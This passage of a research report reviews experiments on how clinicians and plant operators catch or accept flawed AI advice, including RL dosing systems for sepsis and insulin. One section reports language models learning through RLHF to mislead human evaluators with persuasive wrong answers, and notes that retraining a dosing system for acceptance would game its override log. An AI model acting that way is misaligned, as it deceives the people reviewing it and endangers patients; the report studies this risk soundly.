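Scepticism didn't help much either. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. Clinicians with greater familiarity also tended to score lower, presumably because two thirds of the recommendations they turned down were good.

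Other experiments found much stronger effects. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% correctly disagreed with wrong advice on a skin problem. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly:

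| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of the gap may reflect help from the correct suggestions, because neither column shows how the radiologists would have done alone. Even so, the contrast with the antidepressant study is large. One likely reason is that the radiologists saw ten correct suggestions at the start, but Jacobs and colleagues labelled every recommendation as coming from a different model, so their clinicians had no track record to rely on. Mammogram categories also have blurry boundaries, so a suggestion can easily change a radiologist's choice, whereas a psychiatrist may have firm views about particular drugs.

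Errors in a learned policy tend to affect whole groups of similar patients. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested the effect of such errors in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023). They asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether patients with acute breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The study included a standard AI model and several biased ones, one of which rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points.

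### What explanations add

A useful explanation would help reviewers tell sound advice from flawed advice. An explanation that only makes reviewers more willing to accept advice would raise accuracy when most of the advice is good and do harm when it isn't. Experiments therefore have to report the effect on flawed advice separately.

In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, half the clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. The biased models lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with these images and 11.3 without them. *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a modest improvement, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the images may have made no difference.

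Jacobs and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation:

| Explanation shown | Score with good advice | Score with bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo (a statement that the advice used diagnosis codes) | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four relevant items from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules that applied to the patient | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored significantly below the 0.357 they achieved alone only when they received bad advice explained with four items from the history. That score wasn't significantly lower than their score with bad advice and no explanation, so the experiment shows only that the explanation failed to protect clinicians from bad advice, not that it made the advice more persuasive.

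The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* cites an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The second increase was not statistically significant.

The most favourable result for explanations comes from a study of a language model. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases and left GPT-4's own mistakes in its advice. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues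 conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct errors.

Their figures for wrong diagnoses give less support to that conclusion. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists repeated the wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, 30.6% with the plain format, and 80% with a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. The list therefore looks dangerous, but step-by-step reasoning doesn't seem to have made errors easier to reject than the plain format did.

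Part of the gain probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% in the plain format and 65% for the first item on the list. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for these differences in accuracy, but it was no longer significant among cases where all the formats were right or all were wrong. The rates for wrong diagnoses also depend on only four cases for the step-by-step format and seven for the list, and the formats did not all fail on the same cases.

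### Doctors with erroneous advice from language models

A language model can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

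Doctors with sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with partly flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy for the leading diagnosis was 90.5% and 76.1%, respectively. If the scores cover all six cases and the errors affected only the three cases with flawed recommendations, reasoning scores on those three fell by about 28 points. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

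The trial shows how much worse flawed advice is than sound advice. Because it had no group without AI, it does not show whether doctors with access to the flawed recommendations did worse than they would have done alone.

A second trial with the same design, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, calculated from the ratings of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is one of the few additions that clearly helped. Unlike most explanations, it came partly from outside the system that made the error, though it would presumably help less with mistakes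 that all the models share.

Neither trial counted acceptances and rejections separately. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) did so in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a study of 59 nurses and nine doctors from an online panel. Each participant accepted or rejected 21 recommendations, 11 of which were wrong. After every decision, they learned whether the recommendation had been correct and gained or lost points.

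The nurses rejected 50% of the wrong recommendations and 16.5% of the correct ones, a d′ of about 1, compared with 1.5 for the intensive-care doctors in Festor and colleagues' experiment. These figures count 50 missing responses as rejections, so the true rate could be as low as 46% for wrong recommendations or 10% for correct ones, depending on which recommendations those responses were for. The panel company did not check participants' licences, and the task was not meant to test whether nurses could make the diagnoses themselves. Still, they accepted half of the wrong recommendations even though they could see that the system was wrong more often than right.

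Participants trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than sound ones on a seven-point scale, but often accepted them anyway. A survey that measured only trust would have overstated how well they reviewed the recommendations.

### Training that makes errors more convincing

In the trials with ChatGPT, researchers invented the errors. RL can produce errors that are harder to spot, because training selects for whatever the reward favours. In *RL from human feedback* (RLHF), developers reward a language model, usually through a reward model, for answers that people approve of, so a wrong but persuasive answer receives as much reward as a correct one.

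In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people between three and ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer to a programming problem or a question about a long text was correct. The researchers knew the right answers. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 points for the programs, although nobody had designed the model to deceive them.

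A detector that examines a model's internal activity works on models that researchers have deliberately trained to mislead, but it did not work on a model that had learned to mislead by itself. Beigi and colleagues' auditor had a similar weakness with kinds of faults it had not been trained on.

Wen and colleagues' evaluators were short of time and none of their tasks was medical, so the size of the effect could be quite different for a doctor who knows the field. But hospital reviewers are often short of time too.

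The AI Clinician has no such incentive, because its reward depended on survival and not on whether doctors agreed with it. The concern applies mainly to medical language models trained on ratings from people or judge models. But a hospital could introduce the same incentive into a dosing system by retraining it to make recommendations that its doctors accept. The acceptance rate would then rise whether or not the doses improved, so the override log would become poor evidence of their quality.

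### Advice that changes beliefs without changing decisions

Some advice has less influence. Parikh and colleagues asked 51 American oncologists to estimate how long three invented patients with advanced lung cancer would live. They also asked whether the oncologists would refer each patient to palliative care and discuss the patient's wishes for future treatment. The oncologists then saw a survival forecast from an imaginary algorithm that was accurate by design, and answered again.

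The share of estimates within a third of the reference value rose from 54.9% to 75.8%. Estimates improved greatly when doctors saw a forecast in months, but hardly at all when they saw a statement that the patient's prognosis was good or poor compared with their other patients. Despite the better estimates, the oncologists changed only 0.7% of their decisions about palliative care and 1.3% of those about discussing future treatment.

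Recommendations for the patient with the worst prognosis could change little, because more than 90% of the oncologists had already recommended both. Only 43% had recommended palliative care for the patient with the best prognosis. Guidelines favour early referral for her too, but a forecast that she would live for about three years gave the other oncologists no new reason to refer her early.

Unlike the advice in the other experiments, the forecast contained no recommendation. Doctors could simply adopt the AI Clinician's doses or ChatGPT's diagnoses, but the oncologists had to work out what the forecast implied. They had also just committed to a decision. Parikh and colleagues suggest that doctors may stick to decisions they have already made, or that the forecast didn't change their estimates enough for them to act differently.

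Asking doctors to decide first might therefore protect them from bad recommendations but also make good ones less useful. A warning can correct what reviewers believe about a patient without changing what they decide, so a test of a warning has to measure decisions.

### Repeated exposure

In most of these experiments, each clinician saw no more than 25 cases. The AI Clinician would produce about 14 recommendations for an average patient, so 25 cases cover fewer than two patients' stays. Reviewers who used such a system daily would see thousands of recommendations, and their behaviour may change as they form a view of how good it is.

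Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate four effects that a trial could measure at a given time:

- The *immediate effect* compares a person who receives advice for the first time with one who has never had it.
- The *habituation effect* compares a person who has had advice all along with one who receives it for the first time.
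- The *global effect* compares a person who has had advice all along with one who has never had it. It equals the sum of the first two.
- The *skilling effect* compares a person who has just lost the advice with one who has never had it.

Suppose doctors make 70% of decisions correctly on their own and 78% when they first receive advice. After a year of daily use, they check the advice less carefully and get 72% right with it, but only 64% without it. The immediate effect is +8 points, habituation is −6, the global effect is +2 and the skilling effect is −6. A one-session experiment would measure roughly the +8-point immediate effect.

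Running the trial for longer wouldn't necessarily correct this. Many experiments, including those by Nagendran and Jacobs and their colleagues, compare the same clinicians' decisions with and without advice. If such an experiment randomly hid the advice in half of experienced users' cases, it would compare 72% with 64% and again show an 8-point benefit. This overstates the true benefit over never having introduced the system, which is 2 points, because the doctors' decisions without advice have got worse too.

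Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising the decision-makers instead. Some always receive advice, some never do, some start receiving it at different times, and others stop at different times. Comparing these groups at the same moment gives estimates of all four effects, although precise estimates require more participants. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed dealt with changes in behaviour over time.

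With repeated use, people can come to trust an algorithm too much or too little. Wang and Baiocchi model three patterns: growing automation bias, growing fatigue with alerts, and gradual improvement as people learn when the advice is reliable. They did not measure how common each pattern is, but they cite experiments in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people too sceptical later. The mammography experiment suggests that early successes can make people too trusting.

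One would expect quick and clear feedback to favour the third pattern. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 doctors saw 60 invented patients one after another, decided whether to treat each with an invented drug, and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. An AI system had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as hardly sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both groups.

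They treated 89% of the patients with the favourable label and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct answer was 50 for both.

The doctors' own decisions made the labels look right. At those treatment rates, an average doctor would have seen about 19 recoveries among the 30 patients with the favourable label and about 14 among the others, because more of the first group received the drug. That doctor would have left only about three patients in the first group untreated, too few to show how many would have recovered without the drug. The rating of 69.5 almost equals the recovery rate of treated patients, with nothing subtracted for those who would have recovered untreated.

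In a second experiment, the drug had no effect. Doctors again tended to trust the labels and did not realise that the drug was useless.

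## Simulated wards and control rooms, and observation of experts at work

A simulation suite gives doctors some of what a vignette leaves out, such as a body to examine and a nurse to question. The patient is a mannequin, so researchers can still give doctors dangerous advice. Festor and colleagues used such a suite at Imperial College London to measure how often intensive-care physicians stop unsafe doses.

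### The Imperial College experiment

Thirty-eight physicians each assessed six simulated patients with sepsis. The room contained a mannequin they could examine, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a handover note. A researcher played the bedside nurse. After assessing each patient, the physicians chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, rated their confidence, and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion (or a second opinion, if they were senior). A screen then showed the system's recommended doses with four explanations, and the physicians answered the same questions again.

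The physicians also said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended doses automatically. Festor and colleagues asked this separately because a physician may prefer a different dose without considering the suggested one dangerous. The 83% detection rate and 29% false-rejection rate come from this question.

The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, in the format that RL systems for sepsis use, rather than generating them with a learned policy. Each physician received four safe recommendations, including the first, and two unsafe ones. One unsafe recommendation sharply raised the vasopressor dose for a patient with infected, leaky heart valves and high blood pressure. In a pilot, other doctors agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time, according to a companion paper by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), *Eye tracking insights into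 physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*. The researchers told participants that the tool had done well on past records but that nobody had evaluated it prospectively.

This gave 228 trials, 76 with unsafe advice and 152 with safe advice. Physicians stopped 63 of the unsafe recommendations and about 44 of the safe ones. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 75% to 91%. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because each physician contributed two unsafe trials and the calculation treats them as independent.

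The physicians disagreed widely with one another, which may help explain why they stopped 44 safe recommendations. In the companion paper's sample of 19, a physician's first fluid dose differed from the group's average for the same patient by a mean of 217 ml an hour, so even an average dose would have looked odd to many of them.

### Stopped or escalated

According to the abstract, 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe recommendations and 29% rejected safe ones. The 92% includes cases where the physician would have let the unsafe dose through but asked for a senior opinion, while the 29% includes only cases where the physician would have stopped the dose.

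After seeing a safe recommendation, physicians asked for a senior opinion 36% of the time. They therefore stopped or escalated between 36% and 65% of safe recommendations, depending on how often they did both. Counting escalations for both safe and unsafe recommendations gives a sensitivity (d′) between 1.0 and 1.8, compared with 1.5 for stops alone, so including escalation could make the physicians look better or worse at telling safe advice from unsafe. Comparing 92% directly with 29% would give a d′ of about 2.0, which is too high because the 92% includes escalations and the 29% does not.

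The published percentages are enough to reconstruct the 76 unsafe trials, assuming that the 92% counts requests for help made after the physician had seen the advice:

| | Asked for a senior opinion | Did not ask | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped the unsafe dose | 36 | 27 | 63 |
| Let it through | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Total | 43 | 33 | 76 |

Physicians who did not stop the dose asked for help about as often (7 of 13) as those who stopped it (36 of 63). Thirteen cases are few, but they do not suggest that physicians asked for help mainly when they were about to make a mistake. Physicians did become more cautious overall after unsafe advice, since requests for help rose from 40% before any advice to 57% afterward. Festor and colleagues also saw in the dose charts that the physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for help.

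The 92% figure also depends on the senior colleague rejecting the dose. Senior physicians in the experiment stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations themselves. Suppose a colleague with that detection rate reviewed the 43 escalated cases independently. If either doctor could stop a dose, they would stop about 91% of all unsafe recommendations. If the senior's decision replaced the first doctor's, the total would be about 82%, no better than without escalation, because the senior would sometimes release a dose that the first doctor had rightly stopped. A hospital that relies on escalation therefore has to decide whether the senior can overrule the first doctor's decision to stop a dose.

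### Influence on the final dose

A physician can stop a recommendation and still move towards it. Festor and colleagues measured this as

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

Suppose a physician intends to give 0.10 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute, the system recommends 0.50, and the physician settles on 0.18. The physician has moved 0.08 of the 0.40 between the intended and recommended doses, so the influence is 0.08/0.40 = 0.2. The physician may well have rejected the recommended dose as dangerous, yet the patient receives almost twice what the physician first intended.

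Physicians changed at least one dose in 46% of trials. Their influence scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Vasopressor doses changed by an average of 0.08 after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, largely because the unsafe doses were far from normal practice. The average for unsafe advice includes physicians who accepted the unsafe dose, so it doesn't show how much the others changed their doses. A hospital that logs only whether doctors accept or reject advice would not record such changes.

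### Seniority and a persuasive nurse

Junior physicians, with less than five years' experience in intensive care, stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and senior physicians stopped 83%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Juniors wanted a second opinion much more often, 70% of the time compared with 28% for seniors. Juniors stopped or escalated 94% of unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%, which was also not a significant difference. Festor and colleagues suggest that some tools may suit junior doctors only where senior advice is available. At night, when fewer seniors are on the ward, the share of unsafe recommendations that juniors stop or escalate could fall from 94% towards 79%.

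In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe dose to accepting it, and nobody switched the other way. That is about 5%, but with a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 18%.

The nurse's arguments were about the technology's benefits, its limits and the legal position. Festor and colleagues think a short briefing on these points could have prevented both reversals. The nurse used the same script with every physician and had no working relationship with them. A colleague they trusted might have persuaded more of them, in either direction.

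### Where the physicians looked

Participants wore eye-tracking glasses, which gave usable data for only 19 people, half of the group. Only six of the 19 were senior. The researchers counted fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one spot, as a rough measure of attention.

After unsafe advice, physicians made about 960 fixations on the system's screen, compared with about 700 after safe advice. They did not look significantly more at the monitor, the chart or the patient. Festor and colleagues see no sign in these results that physicians went back to the clinical data to find out why the advice might be unsafe. The physicians may not have needed to, because they had assessed the patient and chosen a dose only minutes before. A physician who already knows that the patient's blood pressure is high can reject a drug that raises it without checking again.

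The screen showed four explanations at once: how much better the system rated its recommended dose than the alternatives, how it expected the dose to change the patient's risk of death, the five most important measurements, and the three most influential past cases. The companion paper reports an average of 94 fixations per explanation after unsafe advice and 75 after safe advice. The difference was not significant, but Nagendran and colleagues calculate that their sample was too small to detect a difference reliably, so physicians may still have looked at the explanations somewhat more when the advice alarmed them.

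This experiment could hardly test whether explanations expose bad advice, because each patient's explanations were the same whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe. Every physician also saw all four explanations, so there was no comparison group without them. Thirteen unsafe doses got through despite the explanations, but the results don't show whether better explanations would have stopped them. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment with people outside medicine in which adding an explanation, good or poor, made advice more influential.

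The physicians' ratings of usefulness did not track how much they looked at the explanations, for any of the four types. They rated explanations in general at 3.2 out of 4, but the past cases at only 1.4.

They also blinked about twice as often while looking at the system's screen as while looking at the patient, chart and monitor. People usually blink less when they concentrate, so the participants may have studied the clinical information more closely than the screen, although reading a dense paper chart could explain part of the difference.

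### How far the detection rate applies to real wards

Most of the experiment's simplifications probably raised the detection rate. The researchers wrote the advice and checked their labels with other doctors, so the unsafe doses were ones that most doctors would recognise as unsafe. A learned policy can go wrong in ways that nobody planned and few doctors would notice.

The unsafe doses were also extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the detection rate. In the companion paper, physicians' final vasopressor doses differed from the recommended dose by an average of 0.04 when the advice was safe and 0.30 when it was unsafe. Physicians' first doses differed from the group's average by about 0.04. Safe vasopressor advice was therefore about as close to a physician's choice as a colleague's dose would have been, and unsafe advice was several times further away. A physician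 who stopped every vasopressor dose far from their own would have done well in this experiment, but with a real RL policy, that rule would also stop many improvements. An error like the moderate dose that the AI Clinician recommended for the patient recovering from bypass surgery would be harder to catch.

The lack of time pressure probably helped the physicians too. They took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient. At that pace, a doctor reviewing hourly recommendations for ten patients would spend 54 minutes of every hour on them. Doctors who already knew their patients would need less time, but they would also face interruptions and competing emergencies.

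A third of the recommendations were unsafe, and, as with the vignettes, such frequent flaws should raise the detection rate. The effect may be smaller here than the theory predicts, because nobody told the physicians how common unsafe advice was and six patients are too few to learn it from. But people in an experiment about AI safety may expect deliberately unsafe advice, and the question about stopping an automatic dose would have made the physicians think about danger.

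Choosing a dose before seeing the advice may also have protected them, whereas on a ward the recommendation could be on the screen before the doctor has formed a view. The experiment measured only the effect of the first encounter with the tool, which Wang and Baiocchi call the immediate effect, so it would not show any complacency or distrust that builds up over months.

Other features of the simulation made errors harder to catch than on a real ward. A mannequin doesn't look ill like a patient, and physicians couldn't run extra tests, discuss the case with the whole team or wait to see how a small dose worked. Staff on real wards also have later chances to catch a mistake, for example when the blood pressure rises too far after the first hour. The share of unsafe doses that continue for long might therefore be lower than 17%. However, one busy doctor would almost certainly catch fewer than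 83% of subtle, rare errors at first sight.

### Ignoring, trusting and negotiating

Clinicians who talk through their decisions often do something between accepting and rejecting a recommendation, which a detection rate does not capture. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt the AI Clinician on a newer edition of the Boston records and showed its recommendations to 24 clinicians from a large American hospital system. Fifteen were senior physicians, and the rest were physicians in specialist training or advanced practice providers, who also make treatment decisions in intensive care.

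Each clinician joined a video call and thought aloud while choosing treatments for four real patients from the records. They could start or increase fluids, stop or reduce them, or leave them unchanged, and had the same options for the vasopressor. They saw no recommendation for the first patient and only the recommendation for the second. For the third, they also saw the measurements used to assign the patient's state. For the fourth, they saw five possible treatments ranked by the policy's scores, along with how often past clinicians had chosen each one. The researchers picked moments when the policy disagreed with what most past clinicians had done, so the advice was harder to accept than a typical recommendation.

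When clinicians saw the policy's advice, they made the same choice as the policy in about 42% of decisions. Without the advice, they would have matched it 33% of the time. Most of the agreement was therefore probably not caused by the advice, and a hospital that counted every match as an acceptance would greatly overestimate the advice's influence.

From the recordings, Sivaraman and colleagues identified four patterns of behaviour:

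| Pattern | Clinicians | Decisions with advice | Decisions the advice did not affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore: decided entirely by themselves | 7 | 21 | 21 |
| Negotiate: accepted parts of the advice | 12 | 36 | 18 |
| Consider: accepted or rejected it whole | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Trust: always accepted at least part | 2 | 6 | 0 |

The advice did not affect 45 of the 72 decisions. Only three clinicians simply accepted or rejected each recommendation, as most experiments assume reviewers do. The largest group instead negotiated over the recommendations. One clinician agreed that a vasopressor might be needed but wanted to give fluids first and wait a couple of hours. Another started to follow a recommendation for vasopressors, noticed that the patient had received no fluids, and added some. A third agreed with the overall plan and was happy to let the system set the exact amount of fluid.

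Doctors who negotiate with a recommendation may be practising good medicine, but they give treatments that nobody has evaluated. The AI Clinician's Q-values estimate outcomes on the assumption that the doctor keeps following the policy, so they don't apply to a doctor who gives half the recommended dose now and reconsiders in two hours. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that negotiation also makes trials harder to interpret, since researchers would need a way to count partial and delayed acceptance.

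The advice also affected people who didn't follow it. Clinicians made the choice favoured by most senior physicians in 63% of decisions without advice and 50% with it. Of the 36 assisted decisions that differed from that choice, only six fully matched the system's recommendation. The advice seems to have led some clinicians to depart from usual practice without following it. The change was not statistically significant, and the unassisted decision always came first, so fatigue or practice at the task could have contributed. Some clinicians who ignored the system said it had made them doubt a decision they then kept.

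Explanations made the system seem more useful without changing how often clinicians agreed with it. They also made cases feel harder. Clinicians rated patients about one point more difficult on a seven-point scale when they saw the ranked treatments than when they had no advice. One clinician spent time trying to work out why the explanation left out a measurement he thought important.

The clinicians had mixed reasons for rejecting advice. Eight of the 24 expected the system to follow the sepsis guidelines, which call for fluids before vasopressors, and some of them dismissed early vasopressors for that reason. That might be a mistake, because some evidence favours starting vasopressors early. Others objected to real oddities in the policy's design. It sometimes suggested 75 ml of fluid over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". Its dose levels come from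 the doses in the records, where most four-hour blocks probably involved little fluid. Finding faults in a policy as a whole is normally an auditor's job, but here the reviewers' objections helped to reveal one.

Eleven clinicians said they would settle such disagreements at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs to see whether extra fluid would help or examining the heart with ultrasound. The system has no access to these tests, which provide the kind of independent information that raises a reviewer's sensitivity. Clinicians who can examine the patient might therefore judge recommendations better than these 24 could on a video call.

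Less encouragingly, clinicians tended to trust or doubt the system to the same degree for every patient. A good reviewer would trust it more for some patients than for others, since its reliability varies. However, each clinician made only three assisted decisions, which are few to judge this from. The study can't show how often clinicians caught wrong recommendations, because nobody knew which ones were right. Thinking aloud may also have changed how the clinicians decided. Nagendran and colleagues mention this drawback in explaining why they tracked eye movements instead.

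### Operators in a simulated chemical plant

In a control room, the advice can come from a policy trained on a simulator of the plant. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) tested such an assistant on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Forty-seven participants handled three faults, in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes. In one, the methanol tank's pressure control failed, and the operator had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the third, a second critical alarm led to a flood of alarms while the reactor was at risk of overheating.

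All participants had written procedures on screen. About half also had an assistant with two parts, a model built from expert knowledge of the plant and an RL policy. The model detected the fault, identified its cause and showed the steps to take. When a step required an exact setting, the policy supplied it. The policy's reward was the negative of the total distance between the plant's measurements and their targets.

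The framework checks the policy's recommendations against an expert model, which gives a range for each setting. The screen shows the policy's exact number only if it falls within that range. Otherwise the operator sees only the range. This keeps wild recommendations from reaching the operator, but it would also hide a good setting that the experts had not foreseen and show a bad one that fell inside the range.

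With the assistant, participants reacted sooner, recovered from critical alarms faster and chose settings closer to those in the procedure manual. They also faced fewer alarms and reported a lower workload. Yet the plant's final condition was about the same in both groups, and Abbas and colleagues rated overall performance higher in the group without the assistant. This rating is hard to interpret because they define overall performance by recovery time, on which the assisted group did better. Elsewhere they describe it as how correctly participants stabilised the plant.

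Assisted participants also had lower situational awareness, meaning they understood less about what the plant was doing and what would happen next. According to the paper's abstract, awareness increased, but the group comparison in its results shows a decrease. That comparison uses averages on a common scale without significance tests, so none of these differences is certain. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), a related paper by many of the same researchers, also reports better performance and less workload, and warns that awareness may decline as operators become too dependent on the guidance.

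Lower awareness matters for review because operators need their own understanding of the plant's state to recognise a bad recommendation. The eye-tracking maps show that assisted participants looked mostly at the suggestions instead of the procedures, and they opened fewer of the screens that display individual parts of the plant. This saves time when the advice is right, but it also means operators have seen less of the evidence that could reveal an error.

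Within the assisted group, however, people who followed the policy's numbers more closely tended to score higher on one measure of awareness, so dependence may not be the whole explanation. Perhaps those who understood the situation best also found the suggestions easiest to carry out.

Abbas and colleagues assumed that the policy's suggestions were optimal and did not plant any errors, so their experiment could not measure how often participants detect bad suggestions. They support the assumption by noting that participants who departed further from the suggested settings took longer to recover the plant. This is weak evidence, because participants who were already struggling would probably have departed further and recovered later anyway. Agreement between doctors and a sepsis policy is weak evidence for the same reason.

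They also cite an experiment on decision support for nuclear plants in which 32 trained graduate students had to identify the right procedure for an abnormal situation. The support system cut both errors and decision time by 25%. Operators can benefit from good advice, but these averages don't show how they would respond to a bad recommendation.

Operators, like the clinicians, used the assistant in different ways. Some followed its steps and exact settings, some kept to the written procedures, and some checked one against the other. During the alarm flood, participants with the assistant struggled both to recover the plant and to follow the suggested settings precisely. Abbas and colleagues propose a model that predicts from the control-room logs when an operator is likely to fail, so that the system can offer to take over and ask for approval. The operator would then have to review the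 system's plan when they are least able to check it.

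## Clinical trials and systems in use

Few policies trained by reinforcement learning have given advice about real patients. The evidence for OVISS, for example, still comes from records. RL-DITR, which recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, is an exception. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how work on it progressed from past records to a small trial in Shanghai. Insulin suits this kind of test better than sepsis drugs do, because a blood test shows within hours whether a dose was about right. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, and too much can cause hypoglycaemia, in which glucose falls so low that the patient may lose consciousness.

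### How RL-DITR chooses a dose

The team started with the records of 12,981 patients, covering 119,941 days of treatment, and divided each day into seven periods around meals and bedtime. They first trained a *patient model*, which predicts a patient's next glucose readings from the patient's history and a proposed insulin dose. On test records, its predictions were off by 2.1 mmol/L on average. This is a fairly large error for a single reading, since the target range of 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L is only 6.1 mmol/L wide, but the predictions followed the general trend.

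The policy was then trained on the patient model. For each dose the policy proposed, the model predicted the resulting glucose, and a formula turned that into a reward between −1 and 1. In the formula's standard form, the reward peaks at about 6.2 mmol/L, falls to roughly zero at 10 and reaches −1 at about 12. Any value below 3.9 also earns −1. An auditor could see from the formula alone that a reading of 3.8, which a sweet drink would usually correct, earns the same reward as a reading of 1.8, which is an emergency.

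Practice on a model alone would be risky, because the policy could learn to exploit the model's errors. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it to minimise a sum of three terms:

L = L_records + L_simulated + L_imitation

The first term favours doses that were followed by good glucose values in the records. The second does the same for courses of treatment simulated by the patient model. The third grows as the policy's dose moves away from the one the doctor gave. All three had the same weight. In use, the system simulates several plans for the next day and recommends the one with the highest predicted value.

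The imitation term serves much the same purpose as the penalty for departing from current practice that Laidlaw and colleagues tested. It also makes the doses easy to accept. On test records, RL-DITR's doses differed from the doctors' by an average of only 1.1 units, so doctors reviewing them would seldom face the hard form of the reviewer's dilemma. However, a policy this close to current practice has less room to improve on it.

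Wang and colleagues also report good scores from weighted importance sampling, and better glucose control in patients whose doctors happened to give the recommended dose. Both kinds of result had made bad sepsis policies look good, so the tests with doctors are stronger evidence.

### Doctors' decisions on RL-DITR's doses

In the first of these tests, three specialists agreed on the right doses for 40 past patients. RL-DITR's doses differed from theirs by 1.18 units on average. Junior doctors were off by 1.46 units, doctors with four to seven years' experience by 1.27, and senior doctors by 0.95. For about 81% of the 226 doses, RL-DITR adjusted the insulin in the same direction as the specialists and came within 20% of their dose. The specialists would have chosen noticeably different doses in the other 42 or so cases, though some of RL-DITR's doses in those cases were probably acceptable.

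The hospital then installed the system, and in May 2022 three endocrinologists reviewed 40 of its plans for 20 current patients. They repeated the review after using the system daily for at least two weeks, and this time they adopted 77.5% of the plans. The paper reports this as a 31.25% increase, so the first adoption rate was 46% if the increase is in percentage points, or 59% if it is relative to the starting value.

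Wang and colleagues conclude that the doctors were coming to trust the system. That seems right, but nothing suggests that the system had improved. The doctors may have learned that its doses worked, or they may have begun to check them less carefully. Either change would raise the adoption rate, and Wang and Baiocchi would count either as habituation.

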